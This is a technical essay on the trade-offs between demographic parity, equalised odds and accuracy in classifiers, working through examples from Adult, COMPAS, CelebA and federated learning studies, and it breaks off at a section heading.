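Rejecting a man with a score of 0.55 adds only 0.1 expected mistakes, because rejecting him is wrong with probability 0.55 and accepting him is wrong with probability 0.45, whereas rejecting a man with a score of 1 adds a whole mistake. The accuracy lost by enforcing parity therefore depends on how many people have scores near one half.

Two invented datasets each contain 1,000 men and 1,000 women, with base rates of 30% for men and 10% for women. In the clear-cut dataset, every score is 0 or 1. In the uncertain dataset, 100 men have a score of 0.9, 200 have 0.55 and the other 700 have about 0.14, while 100 women have a score of 0.8 and the other 900 have about 0.02. Without a fairness condition, the most accurate classifier selects 300 men and 100 women in both datasets.

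The best way to reach parity in the uncertain dataset is to reject the 200 men who score 0.55, which adds 20 expected mistakes. In the clear-cut dataset, every way of reaching parity adds at least 200 mistakes.

| | Clear-cut dataset | Uncertain dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Base-rate gap | 20 points | 20 points |
| Parity gap before correction | 20 points | 20 points |
| Sum of error rates before correction | 0% | 24% |
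| Sum of error rates under parity | 20% | 26% |
| Rise in overall error | 10 points | 1 point |

The two datasets have the same base rates and original selection rates, but enforcing parity reduces accuracy ten times as much in one as in the other.

A sensible correction starts with the predictions it can change with the least loss of accuracy. Zeng and colleagues prove that each further point cut from the parity gap lowers accuracy by at least as much as the point before it, so halving the gap reduces accuracy by at most half as much as closing it.

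Xian, Yin and Zhao (2022), in *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing*, calculate the exact minimum error under demographic parity. They treat a person's chance of being misclassified as the distance between the person's score and the decision, where rejection is 0 and selection is 1. Someone with a score of 0.55 has a 0.45 chance of being misclassified if selected and a 0.55 chance if rejected. The minimum error is the smallest average distance that scores must move for everyone to end at 0 or 1, with the same share of ones in each group. If every score is already 0 or 1, this minimum depends only on the base rates and group sizes. Otherwise it depends on the whole distribution of scores in each group.

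Parity can sometimes be achieved without reducing accuracy even when base rates differ. If every man had a score of 0.3 and every woman a score of 0.1, the most accurate classifier would select nobody, so its selection rates would already be equal and would need no correction. However, that classifier would be useless for finding high earners.

Parity can also add errors when base rates are equal. Suppose that 20% of 1,000 men and 20% of 1,000 women have a high income, and that the features identify the high-earning men with certainty but provide no information about which women earn more, so every woman has a score of 0.2. The ordinary classifier selects 200 men and no women. The way to reach parity with the fewest added errors is to select 200 women at random. On average, 160 of these selections are wrong and 40 are right, a net increase of 120 errors, or 6% of the 2,000 people. Zhao and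 Gordon's limit is zero here because the base rates are equal. The added errors occur because the features are much more informative about men than about women.

Measured losses from demographic parity also vary. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) examines decisions for which the available resources fix the number of people selected. Parity then replaces men just above a common threshold with women just below it, and each replacement loses the difference between their scores. The average loss of accuracy for each dataset ranged from almost nothing to 2.6 percentage points and depended heavily on the selection rate. Corbett-Davies and colleagues conclude from the Broward County data that the trade-off can be large, but they measure public safety, weighing violent crimes prevented against the cost of detention, so their result isn't directly comparable with a loss of accuracy.

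### How far the theorem reaches

Zhao and Gordon trained an ordinary neural network on Adult. Its error rates for men and women added up to 27.5% (their figures imply about 19.5% for men and 8.0% for women). Exact parity requires a sum of at least 19.7%, which the network already exceeded, so the theorem did not rule out reaching parity without additional errors. The theorem alone therefore cannot explain why the network became less accurate when they added an adversary to its training.

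The network's selection rates for men and women were 18.9 points apart. Closing that gap by selecting more women would change the prediction for about 6.2% of all the people in the dataset. If those women had an average score of 0.2 (an assumption, since the paper doesn't report scores), then by the threshold argument each would add 0.6 expected mistakes, and the overall error rate would rise by about 3.7 points. Raising the men's threshold slightly at the same time would make this increase smaller, because the first men no longer selected would have scores close to one half. The increase would be zero only if everyone whose prediction changed had a score of exactly one half.

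Some of the accuracy that a correction loses may be due to the method rather than demographic parity itself. Xian and colleagues raise this problem, and the minimum error they derive helps separate the two. One can apply the best group thresholds to an ordinary network's scores and compare the result with adversarial training on the same data. If the thresholds give the same parity gap with fewer errors, parity doesn't require the extra errors made by adversarial training. The comparison doesn't require perfect scores. Thresholds can equalise selection rates for any score, and Xian and colleagues show that the accuracy lost by using an imperfect score is limited by the average error in the scores.

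By the theorem, demographic parity must make a classifier less accurate only if the classifier's error rates for the two groups add up to less than the base-rate gap. This may well be true of image classifiers. Suppose that a hair-colour classifier for CelebA is wrong about 7% of the women and 2% of the men in the official test images, where the base-rate gap is about 18 points. Its error rates add up to 9%, so demographic parity would at least double the sum. The relevant gap is the one in the data used to measure the errors. If a test set has equal numbers of images for every combination of gender and hair colour, the gap is zero and the theorem sets no minimum error, however strongly hair colour depended on gender in the training data.

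Under parity, a classifier's joint error cannot fall below the limit, but it can be far above it. Zhao and colleagues note in their later work on representations that a low bound is necessary for a small joint error but not sufficient. For example, a classifier that decides by coin toss has equal selection rates, but its error rates add up to about 100% whatever the base rates.

The theorem also does not determine which group the errors fall on. Zhao and Gordon consider the extreme case in which everyone in one group has a positive label and nobody in the other does. A classifier that selects everybody is then right about everyone in the first group and wrong about everyone in the second, and one that selects nobody does the reverse. In both cases the two groups' error rates add up to 100%, which is the lowest sum that parity allows. How the errors are divided between the groups depends on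 the common selection rate. For a classifier that minimises overall error, that rate depends on the sizes of the groups.

In the theorem, an error is any prediction that differs from the recorded label, and that label may be wrong. Suppose 310 of the 1,000 women in the earlier example really had high incomes, but only 113 of them were recorded as having high incomes. A classifier that selected exactly the 310 men and 310 women with high incomes would satisfy demographic parity and make no real errors. Measured against the records, it would have an error rate of zero for men and 19.7% for women, the minimum that the theorem allows.

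In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2024) assume that the true base rates are equal and that the training records leave out some members of the disadvantaged group and mark some of its positive cases as negative. If the noise and bias stay within certain limits, the most accurate classifier under demographic parity on the biased records is also the most accurate one for the true labels. A model's scores can't show whether a real dataset meets these conditions, because the model is trained on that dataset.

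## Why do error-rate gaps remain after selection rates are equalised?

Demographic parity fixes how many people a classifier selects from each group, while error rates depend on which people it selects. One identity connects the two. The people a classifier selects from a group are the positives it finds plus the negatives it wrongly accepts, so

selection rate = base rate × true-positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate

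For the men in the earlier table of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, this gives 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.28.

Now suppose a classifier satisfies equalised odds, with the same true-positive rate t and the same false-positive rate f for both sexes. Subtracting the women's version of the identity from the men's leaves

parity gap = base-rate gap × (t − f)

If two groups have base rates of 30% and 10%, and a classifier has a true-positive rate of 70% and a false-positive rate of 10% in both groups, the parity gap is (30% − 10%) × (70% − 10%), or 12 percentage points. The gap can be zero only if the base rates are equal or the true-positive rate equals the false-positive rate. In the second case, the classifier selects high earners no more often than low earners, so its predictions carry no information about income. When base rates differ, therefore, no informative classifier can satisfy both demographic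 parity and equalised odds, as Narla also notes.

A classifier can satisfy demographic parity and have equal true-positive rates while its false-positive rates still differ. Suppose the classifier keeps its predictions for men and selects 280 women, of whom 70 have high incomes. It then selects 70% of the high earners of each sex. But the other 210 women it selects have low incomes, so the false-positive rate is 23% for women and 10% for men. Papers that report only the parity gap and the true-positive gap can therefore show values near zero for a classifier that is far from equalised odds.

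### What a parity gap is made of

Most classifiers have different error rates for each group. The identity then splits the parity gap into three terms, with every gap measured as men minus women:

parity gap = base-rate gap × (women's true-positive rate − women's false-positive rate)
+ men's base rate × true-positive gap
+ (1 − men's base rate) × false-positive gap

In the earlier table, the true-positive rates are 70% for men and 55% for women, and the false-positive rates are 10% and 5%. Of the 18-point parity gap, 10 points come from the difference in base rates, 4.5 from the difference in true-positive rates and 3.5 from the difference in false-positive rates. If the classifier treated men exactly as it treats women with the same income, the 10 points from base rates would remain.

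A correction can therefore reduce the parity gap from 18 points to about 10 by closing the error-rate gaps. To reduce it further, the correction has to open a gap in the other direction. Suppose it selects 280 women, of whom 85 have high incomes. The true-positive rate is now 85% for women and 70% for men, so the gap is still 15 points but now favours women. The false-positive rate for women has risen to 22%.

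The conflict is milder if small gaps are acceptable. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025), for example, aims for approximate versions of parity, equal true-positive rates, equal false-positive rates and predictive parity all at once, on COMPAS and ACSIncome. If the parity gap and both error-rate gaps are at most δ, the three-term formula implies that

true-positive rate − false-positive rate ≤ 2δ / base-rate gap

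in each group. On Adult, with δ at 5 points, the difference between the two rates can't exceed about 0.51, and with δ at 2 points it can't exceed 0.20, which would make for a poor classifier.

COMPAS leaves more room, because its base-rate gap is smaller and rearrest is hard to predict. Narla's logistic regression was right about 68.6% of the test defendants. Since nearly half of all defendants have a positive label, that corresponds to a difference of roughly 0.37 between the two rates. A tolerance of 5 points allows a difference of up to 0.78 on COMPAS, so the inequality doesn't rule out keeping all three gaps within 5 points at no cost in accuracy. (It doesn't guarantee that such a classifier exists, either.)

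### Why ordinary training leaves gaps too

Error-rate gaps usually exist before anyone applies a correction. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, explain why. They measure how far a score is from sufficiency by asking how much a person's group changes the estimated chance of a positive label once the score is known. For a model trained on squared error, they prove that

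average change ≤ 4 × √(excess loss)

where the excess loss is the model's average loss minus that of the best possible score, one that uses both the features and the group. An excess loss of 0.0001 allows an average change of at most 4 points. As a model approaches the best possible score, it also approaches sufficiency, without any fairness term in its training. The result helps less when group membership matters for the prediction and the features don't reveal it, because the excess loss then stays large.

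Equalised odds does not follow in the same way. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt compare the average score of people in one group with the average score of everyone who has the same label. For the best possible score, the typical difference is at least

(share of the label's variance left unexplained) × (average distance of a group's base rate from the overall base rate)

On Adult, the second factor is about 8.7 points. If the features and sex together left half of the variance in the income label unexplained, the average difference would be at least 4.3 points. This lower bound is zero only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

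Error-rate gaps remain because a good score takes base rates into account. When the features leave a person's income uncertain, the best estimate moves towards what is typical for people like them, and high incomes are less common among women. High-earning women therefore tend to get lower scores than high-earning men.

Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt also trained logistic regressions on increasing amounts of Adult data. The loss fell and the scores came closer to sufficiency, but the differences between groups among people with the same label did not shrink, so more data of the same kind won't close these gaps.

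### The dispute over COMPAS

The conflict between sufficiency and equalised odds became public in 2016. ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the COMPAS tool had labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. The company behind the tool replied that this disparity resulted from calibration by race, meaning that a given score implied the same chance of reoffending for Black and white defendants.

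An identity that the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published in 2017 shows how both sides could be right. Call the share of flagged people who have a positive label the precision. The ratio of false positives to true positives is then (1 − precision) / precision. Writing both kinds of positives in terms of the base rate gives

false-positive rate = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × true-positive rate

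If two groups have the same precision and the same true-positive rate, their false-positive rates are proportional to their base-rate odds, p/(1 − p), where p is the group's base rate. The COMPAS base rates are 52.9% for Black defendants and 40.0% for the others, which give odds of 1.12 and 0.67, so the false-positive rate for Black defendants must be about 1.7 times as high. For example, a precision of 65% and a true-positive rate of 60% in both groups give false-positive rates of 36% and 22%.

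Zhao and Gordon restate Chouldechova's theorem that an imperfect yes-or-no classifier can't have both equal precision and equalised odds when base rates differ. Kleinberg and colleagues independently proved a similar result for risk scores.

ProPublica looked at defendants who did not reoffend and measured how often the tool had wrongly flagged them, which is what matters to someone at risk of detention for a crime they would not commit. The company instead looked at defendants with the same score and measured what share reoffended. A judge who relies on the score needs that share to be the same for every group. Otherwise, the judge would have to interpret the score differently depending on the defendant's race.

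If a classifier as accurate as Narla's flagged Black defendants and other defendants equally often, the three-term formula implies that, among defendants with the same outcome, it would flag Black defendants less often, by about 5 percentage points on average. Flagged Black defendants would probably also be more likely to reoffend than other flagged defendants, so a flag would no longer indicate the same risk in both groups.

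### An adversary on Adult

Zhao and Gordon used the Adult dataset to test how strengthening a correction affects overall error. Their network took 114 inputs per person and had three hidden layers of 500, 200 and 100 units. The adversary was attached to the last hidden layer and had one hidden layer of 50 units. They trained the network without an adversary and with the adversary's term weighted at 0.1, 1, 5 and 50, keeping the learning rate, batch size and other settings the same.

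The separate error rates for men and women below follow from the sums and differences that they report.

| Weight of the adversary's term | Overall error | Men's error | Women's error | Gap in error (points) | Parity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 15.7% | 19.5% | 8.0% | 11.5 | 18.9 |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 19.7% | 8.1% | 11.6 | 19.0 |
| 1 | 16.2% | 19.6% | 9.0% | 10.6 | 11.3 |
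| 5 | 16.6% | 20.1% | 9.5% | 10.6 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 20.1% | 23.6% | 12.4% | 11.2 | 2.8 |

At the strongest setting, the parity gap had fallen by 85%, but the gap in overall error was almost the same as without an adversary. Predictions became less accurate for both sexes. Most of the fall in the parity gap had occurred by a weight of 5, where accuracy was 0.9 points lower. Raising the weight to 50 lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points and narrowed the parity gap by only 0.4 points.

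The error gap fell by about a point and then rose most of the way back, though Zhao and Gordon describe it as gradually decreasing. Changes this small could be partly due to chance.

A little arithmetic shows why the gap in error barely moved. A classifier misses the positives it doesn't select and wrongly accepts everyone else it selects, so

error rate = base rate + selection rate − 2 × (share of the group correctly selected)

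Without an adversary, the share correctly selected was about 13.6 points higher for men than for women. With an adversary weight of 50, it was about 5.7 points higher, assuming the network still selected men slightly more often. The parity gap fell by 16.1 points, which alone would have narrowed the error gap by the same amount. But the difference between men and women in correct selections also fell, by 7.9 points. This change counts double in the error gap, so it widened that gap by about 15.8 points and nearly cancelled the narrowing.

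Overall error also doesn't show how the kinds of mistakes change. Zhao and Gordon don't report true-positive rates, but their other figures imply that, at a weight of 5, the rate was at least 7 points higher for women than for men. The gap would be that small only if the network made no false-positive errors on men, so it was probably much larger. For instance, if the network selected 18% of the men and 14.8% of the women, it found about 47% of the high-earning men and 74% of the high-earning women.

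### When similar representations give similar errors

Zhao and Gordon also have a more encouraging result. They prove an upper limit on the gap in overall error:

gap in error ≤ noise + distance + disagreement

- Noise is the error rate of the best possible rule for men plus that of the best possible rule for women. It is above zero if people of the same sex with identical features can have different labels.
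- Distance is the total variation distance between the men's and the women's features, or between their representations if the classifier uses those. This is the term that an adversary tries to shrink.
- Disagreement is the share of people for whom the best rule for men and the best rule for women give different answers. It can be measured among men or among women, and the smaller figure counts.

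If the features determine the label and the same rule is best for both groups, noise and disagreement are zero, so a representation with the same distribution in both groups guarantees equal error rates. This supports using adversarial training when the groups differ in their features but the link between features and label is the same.

In Adult, by contrast, Zhao and Gordon attribute the persistent gap to noise in the data and to differences between the best prediction rules for men and women.

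The theorem's limit is also weak because it can never be smaller than the base-rate gap, whatever representation is used. Its three terms don't depend on the classifier, so the limit must hold even for a classifier that selects nobody. That classifier is wrong about exactly the people with positive labels, so its error gap equals the base-rate gap.

On Adult, the theorem can never guarantee an error gap below 19.7 points, and the network without an adversary already had a gap of only 11.5 points. If an adversary makes the men's and women's representations identical, the distance term becomes zero, but the base-rate gap remains and must appear as noise or disagreement. The guarantee is more useful for data like the bar exam records split by gender, where the base rates are only 2.1 points apart.

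Equal overall error rates do not imply equalised odds. In the earlier example with a perfect ranking, men and women had nearly equal error rates, but all the men's errors were false negatives and all the women's were false positives.

### Recent results on tabular data

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, trained networks with and without a penalty on the difference between the groups' average predictions. They report the parity gap and the true-positive gap, averaged over ten random splits of the data. In ACSTravelTime, another task built from the American Community Survey, the model predicts whether a person has a long commute.

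| Dataset and attribute | Parity gap, before → after (points) | True-positive gap, before → after (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 16.5 → 1.3 | 8.4 → 20.2 |
| Adult, race | 13.5 → 2.5 | 9.3 → 2.2 |
| ACSIncome, sex | 10.3 → 1.0 | 2.1 → 5.4 |
| ACSIncome, race | 10.1 → 0.6 | 7.4 → 4.5 |
| COMPAS, sex | 13.2 → 5.8 | 11.4 → 6.8 |
| COMPAS, race | 17.2 → 8.7 | 19.4 → 7.0 |
| ACSTravelTime, sex | 8.3 → 0.3 | 5.1 → 1.8 |
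| ACSTravelTime, race | 9.3 → 0.8 | 6.2 → 1.3 |

After the correction, the parity gap fell in all eight cases. The true-positive gap fell in six and rose in the two where the task was to predict income and the attribute was sex. The rise on Adult is far larger than the variation between splits. The rise on ACSIncome is less certain because the gap before the correction varied a lot between splits.

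These figures are absolute values, so they don't show which sex had the higher rate. On Adult, the gap very probably reversed. Ordinary classifiers tend to identify a larger share of high-earning men than of high-earning women, while a classifier that has to select women as often as men will select most of the high-earning women. If so, the true-positive gap moved by nearly 29 points, from 8.4 in favour of men to 20.2 in favour of women.

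The three-term formula suggests that the two gaps can shrink together as long as the correction is removing the part of the parity gap that comes from unequal error rates. This part is large when the true-positive gap starts out large, as it did for race on COMPAS. The part that comes from base rates is small when the base rates are close or the classifier isn't very informative. On COMPAS and ACSTravelTime, the uncorrected networks were right only about two-thirds of the time, so even a sizeable base-rate gap would add little to the parity gap.

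For sex on Adult, base rates account for more of the selection-rate gap. If an ordinary classifier finds 55% of the high-earning women and wrongly selects 3% of other women, the difference in base rates contributes about 10 of the 16.5 points. Reducing the gap to 1.3 points therefore takes it well below the roughly 10 points at which men and women could have had equal error rates.

The error-rate gap also depends on the choice of penalty. Three other standard penalties also increased the true-positive gap for sex on Adult, to between 12 and 19 points. Liu, Chen and colleagues propose a penalty that compares the whole distribution of predictions in each group. It reduced the parity gap to 2.4 points and the true-positive gap to 2.3, with 83.3% accuracy, compared with 85.6% for the uncorrected network.

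That result is consistent with the identity, because parity and equal true-positive rates are compatible. The remaining difference must show up mostly in the false-positive rates. For example, if the network selected half of the high earners of each sex and wrongly selected 11% of the low-earning women, it could select only about 3% of the low-earning men. Precision, the share of selected people who had high incomes, also differed between men and women by 25 to 37 points under all five penalties.

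Adversarial training did worse in the same comparison. On Adult, it left an average parity gap of 16.3 points, almost the same as with no correction, and the results varied widely between runs. Zhao and Gordon's adversary had nearly closed the gap on the same dataset, so the size of the remaining gap depends a good deal on how the adversary is built and tuned.

Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, used an adversary differently, to train a tabular foundation model. This is a network trained in advance on many tables. Given some labelled rows, it predicts the labels of new rows without further training. Kenfack and colleagues trained theirs on synthetic tables, each time picking a random column as the protected attribute for the adversary to predict.

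One study tested its model on 120 tasks from the American Community Survey, covering five labels, three protected attributes and eight states. Compared with the strongest ordinary foundation model, versions of the study's model reduced the parity, true-positive and equalised-odds gaps by 32% to 75%, while accuracy fell by 2% to 11%. On average, all three gaps shrank together.

This fits the three-term formula, since a reduction of 75% or less leaves at least a quarter of the average parity gap. Stronger settings also reduced accuracy, and the criteria conflict less when predictions are less informative. But an average over 120 tasks can hide individual tasks where one gap rose while another fell, as happened for sex on Adult.

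Small groups can also make error-rate gaps look much larger than they are. Narla compared six racial groups on COMPAS, measuring the gap as the difference between the highest and lowest group rates. For one model, the equalised-odds gap was 100 percentage points, the largest possible. The test set included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and a rate calculated from a single person can only be 0% or 100%. Among groups with at least 30 test records, the gap was 29.6 points.

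## Which group bears the errors?

With a perfect ranking on Adult, a common selection rate of 11.3% puts all the errors that demographic parity causes on men, and a rate of 31.0% puts them all on women. Lei, Gohari and Farnia (2024), in *On the Inductive Biases of Demographic Parity-based Fair Learning Algorithms*, proved that the classifier with the fewest errors goes to one of these extremes. If one group makes up more than half of the data, the best common selection rate is that group's base rate. (When there are more than two possible labels, the predictions in every group follow the distribution of labels in the majority.)

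The theorem assumes that the features and the group together determine the label, so a perfect classifier exists. It uses the 0-1 loss, which weights every mistake equally. The classifier may use group membership and decide some cases at random.

### Why the majority's base rate wins

Men make up 67.3% of Adult, so 1,000 typical records include 673 men and 327 women. When the common selection rate is between the two groups' base rates, raising it by one percentage point removes about 6.7 misses among the men and adds about 3.3 wrong selections among the women. Total errors therefore fall as the rate rises towards the men's base rate.

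| Common selection rate | High-earning men missed | Low-earning women wrongly selected | Errors per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.3% | 133 | 0 | 133 |
| 21% | 67 | 32 | 99 |
| 31% | 0 | 64 | 64 |

At the best rate, the classifier is right about every man and wrong about 19.7% of the women, but its overall error is 6.4%. Zhao and Gordon warn that overall error can be small even when the error for a minority is large, and the gap between the two widens as the minority shrinks. If women were 5% of the records, the overall error would be about 1%, but the classifier would still be wrong about 19.7% of the women.

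If women were 51% of the records, the best rate would change to 11.3%, and all the errors would be high-earning men the classifier misses. About half of American adults are women, so men are the majority in Adult because of how the dataset was put together. A correction trained on it would favour the men's rate only because of that majority.

With more than two groups and labels without noise, the formula that Xian and colleagues give makes the minimum error the average distance between the groups' base rates and the common selection rate, weighted by group size. The best common rate is therefore the weighted median of the base rates. If everyone in the data is ordered by their group's base rate, this is the base rate of the middle person's group. A group with more than half of the people always contains that person. If no group is that large, the best rate may differ from the largest group's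 base rate, and the largest group then bears errors. For example, if three groups make up 40%, 35% and 25% of the data and have base rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, the best common rate is 20%, the base rate of the second-largest group.

### Approximate parity and other penalties

Suppose the majority's share of the data is ½ + δ and the classifier may have a small parity gap. For two groups and a yes-or-no label, the theorem gives

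distance from either group's selection rate to the majority's base rate ≤ (1 + 1/(2δ)) × parity gap

Lei and colleagues write the limit as (½ + 1/(4δ)) × ε, where ε is the cap on a measure that equals twice the parity gap in this case. The limit depends on δ because moving the common rate d points away from the majority's base rate adds errors in ½ + δ of the data and can save errors in at most ½ − δ of it, so the net loss is at least 2δ × d. When the groups are almost equal in size, this loss is very small and the limit allows nearly any rate.

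On Adult, δ is 0.173, so the distance can be at most 3.9 times the parity gap. For a gap of 5 points, this bound is 19.5 points, almost the whole difference between the base rates. The bound is loose, though. Solving the two-group problem directly shows that the best classifier still selects 31% of men, and selects women at that rate minus the permitted gap, here 26%.

Many corrections penalise other measures of dependence between prediction and group, such as mutual information or maximal correlation (the highest correlation that recoding the two variables can produce). Lei and colleagues prove weaker results for these measures, limiting only the average distance across groups, weighted by group size. If a minority is 5% of the data, an average distance of 1 point still allows a distance of 20 points in the minority. These limits also shrink slowly. Reducing the permitted mutual information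 by a factor of 100 reduces the limit by only a factor of 10.

### When the features don't determine the label

In real data, people of the same sex with the same features can have different incomes. Lei and colleagues extend the theorem to this case by using total variation loss instead, which measures how far a randomised prediction is from the true chance of each label. For someone with a 30% chance of a high income, this loss is smallest when the classifier predicts a high income 30% of the time, although the classifier would make the fewest errors by never predicting one.

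The extension also requires the features to multiply the chance of each label by the same factor in every group, which is a strict condition when base rates differ. Suppose a certain education and job double the chance of a high income for both sexes, from 31.0% to 62.0% for men and from 11.3% to 22.6% for women. The chance of a low income then falls by a factor of 0.55 for men but only 0.87 for women, which breaks the condition. With yes-or-no labels, features that occur in both groups can satisfy it only if they are useless for predicting the label within each group. A further theorem allows small departures from the condition. Lei and colleagues concede that they couldn't check it on their datasets because these have too many features. It almost certainly fails on Adult.

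Even without the condition, group size affects which group bears the errors, because the larger group's threshold moves less. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022) also note this in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness*.

However, the best common selection rate isn't always the larger group's. In the earlier invented dataset, 200 of 1,000 men had a score of 0.55 and most women had a score near 0.02. If the number of men doubles, rejecting the 400 borderline men adds 40 expected mistakes, while selecting 200 more women instead adds about 190. The best common rate is therefore the women's 10%, even though two-thirds of the people are men. Men would have to outnumber women by more than nine to one before the men's rate became the better choice.

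### Experiments with an 80/20 split

Lei and colleagues resampled their data so that one group made up 80% of the training and test records. This majority was men in Adult and non-white defendants in COMPAS. They trained neural networks with and without a penalty on a smoothed estimate of the parity gap, and recorded the share of each group that the network predicted to be negative (low income or no rearrest). The last row for each dataset shows their remedy, described below.

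| Dataset and training | Minority predicted negative | Majority predicted negative | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, ordinary | 74.7% | 46.0% | 68.0% |
| COMPAS, parity penalty | 49.0% | 46.3% | 66.8% |
| COMPAS, penalty with remedy | 62.5% | 61.6% | 66.0% |
| Adult, ordinary | 92.3% | 74.0% | 85.1% |
| Adult, parity penalty | 77.3% | 75.0% | 83.2% |
| Adult, penalty with remedy | 84.6% | 83.4% | 82.5% |

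In both datasets, the penalty left the majority's rate almost unchanged and moved the minority's rate to match it. Logistic regressions with a penalty on maximal correlation did the same.

The consequences for the minority differ between the two datasets. On COMPAS, the share of white defendants predicted to be rearrested doubled, from 25.3% to 51.0%. On Adult, the share of women predicted to have a high income rose from 7.7% to 22.7%, and a woman who benefits from such a prediction may not object if it is wrong. The table doesn't give error rates by group, but overall accuracy on Adult fell by 1.9 points. If women, who were a fifth of the test set, bore the whole loss, accuracy for them fell by 9.5 points.

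Resampling to an 80/20 split strengthens the pull towards the majority. Under the threshold rule, the minority's threshold moves four times as far as the majority's, compared with about twice as far in the original Adult data, where men are 67.3% of the sample.

Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, trained two kinds of model on the Adult dataset to withstand deliberately altered inputs, at four strengths of alteration. They then imposed increasingly strict limits on the parity gap. In all eight cases, stricter limits lowered accuracy and reversed the sign of the gap in true-positive rates between men and women. A lower threshold for women and a higher one for men would produce the same reversal.

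The most extreme result comes from a version of CelebA with gender as the label and hair colour treated as the protected attribute. Lei and colleagues raised the share of blond people, who are mostly women in CelebA, from 15% to 80%. An ordinary network classified 57.3% of the non-blond minority as female, while a network with a mutual-information penalty classified 98.8% of them as female, including nearly all the men.

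Lei and colleagues say overall accuracy was almost unchanged, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. At least 41.5% of the non-blond people, who made up a fifth of the data, received a different prediction. If the ordinary network was usually right about them, overall accuracy should have fallen by several points.

### A model shared between sites

The majority group in a whole dataset can be a minority at one site that uses the model. Lei and colleagues tested this with federated learning, in which several clients, such as hospitals or company branches, train one model without sharing their records. They divided 12,000 Adult records among four clients, with one sex making up 80% of the records at the first client and 20% at the other three.

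| Training on Adult | First client's accuracy | Other clients' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Shared model, no correction | 82.5% | 90.3% |
| Shared model, parity penalty | 74.8% | 89.9% |
| Separate models, parity penalty | 79.0% | 88.2% |
| Shared model, penalty with remedy | 79.3% | 89.6% |

The correction reduced accuracy by 7.7 points at the first client and by 0.4 points at the others. The first client would have done better to train a corrected model on its own records, so it had little reason to take part.

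Lei and colleagues describe the first client as mostly female, but the accuracies fit a mostly male one. Zhao and Gordon's ordinary network was wrong about 19.5% of men and 8.0% of women. At those rates, accuracy would be about 90% for a client with 80% women and about 83% for one with 80% men. If the description swaps the sexes, the shared correction probably pulled high-income predictions towards the women's lower rate, and the added errors at the first client were mainly high-earning men predicted to have low incomes.

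In a similar test on CelebA, the first client's accuracy fell from 94.8% to 65.6%. When this client trained a corrected model alone, accuracy reached only 69.7%, so about 25 points of the loss came from imposing parity on its own data and about four from sharing the model.

*pFedFair* (Lei, Gong and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the previous year's study, used five clients and made women the majority in Adult, with 8,400 women and 3,600 men. Stronger penalties again moved predictions towards the majority's rate, on Adult and on three other datasets. Accuracy fell less than in the earlier study, from 85.1% to 81.9% at the client with mostly men. A corrected model trained locally was equally accurate there, but the shared model's parity gap was nearly three times as large. On COMPAS, the client with a different majority lost 2.0 points of accuracy, within the other clients'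 range of 1.3 to 2.2.

One solution is to train the shared model for accuracy and let each client apply the parity penalty to its own copy. A client with mostly men can then settle near the men's rate, while the others settle near the women's. On Adult, this gave the mostly male client 84.7% accuracy and a smaller parity gap than local training. It doesn't protect the minority within each client, since each copy can still lean towards the local majority.

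### Training against the worst group proportions

The remedy in the 2024 paper by Lei and colleagues, sensitive attribute-based distributionally robust optimisation (SA-DRO), changes how much each group counts during training. It alternates between raising the weight of the group with the higher loss and adjusting the model to reduce the reweighted loss plus the parity penalty. The weights must stay within a set distance of the real group proportions. If that distance is large enough, the model can no longer reduce its loss by putting all the errors on a small group.

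With a perfect ranking on Adult, guarding against every possible set of proportions would require equal error rates for men and women. Both sexes would be selected at a rate of about 21%, halfway between their base rates, and each would have an error rate of 9.85%. In the experiments, the remedy also brought the groups' rates close to the midpoint of their original values. It lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on COMPAS and 0.7 on Adult compared with the parity penalty alone.

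The remedy moves errors from the minority to the majority, and because the majority is larger, the total number of errors rises. It can also give the minority fewer favourable predictions. On Adult, the share of women predicted to have a high income fell from 22.7% under the penalty alone to 15.4% with the remedy.

In the federated test on Adult, the remedy restored 4.5 of the 7.7 points that the first client had lost. The parity gap there widened from 2.2 to 4.1 points, so some of the recovered accuracy may come from looser parity. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) makes the related criticism that SA-DRO gives no numerical guarantee about the remaining gap, because it uses a penalty instead of a fixed limit on unfairness.

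Lei and colleagues also say their theory doesn't cover cross-entropy, a common loss for training classifiers, and they leave corrections applied before or after training to future work. Zeng and colleagues partly address those corrections. They design three methods: one resamples the data before training, one reweights errors during training, and one adjusts thresholds after training. All three aim for the same classifier, the most accurate one that satisfies demographic parity, so group size should affect all of them. The theorem doesn't extend to equalised odds.

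A small group also makes it harder to know whether a correction will work on new data. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) bounds the difference between the parity gap in training and the gap on new data, using a term that depends on the sizes of the two groups, n₀ and n₁:

1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2)

For 1,000 people in two equal groups, this is about 0.004. For groups of 950 and 50, it is about 0.020, five times as large, and nearly all of it comes from the smaller group.

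## What happens in face classifiers trained on CelebA?

A photograph of a face usually reveals gender, so a classifier trained on CelebA can use gender even when it isn't an input feature. Deep image networks also have enough weights to fit almost every training label, even labels assigned at random. Income models rarely fit their training labels this closely, partly because people with identical records can have different incomes.

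A network that classifies Blond Hair correctly on every training image has no gap in error rates between men and women on the training set. On new photographs it makes mistakes, probably more often on blond men, because the training set has fewer than 1,400 of them.

When a classifier reaches zero training error, its parity gap on the training set equals the base-rate gap, which is 22 points for Blond Hair and 40 for Attractive. A penalty on the parity gap therefore continues to affect training after that point, whereas a penalty on error-rate gaps has no effect because every group's error rate is already zero.

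### Penalties that made predictions worse

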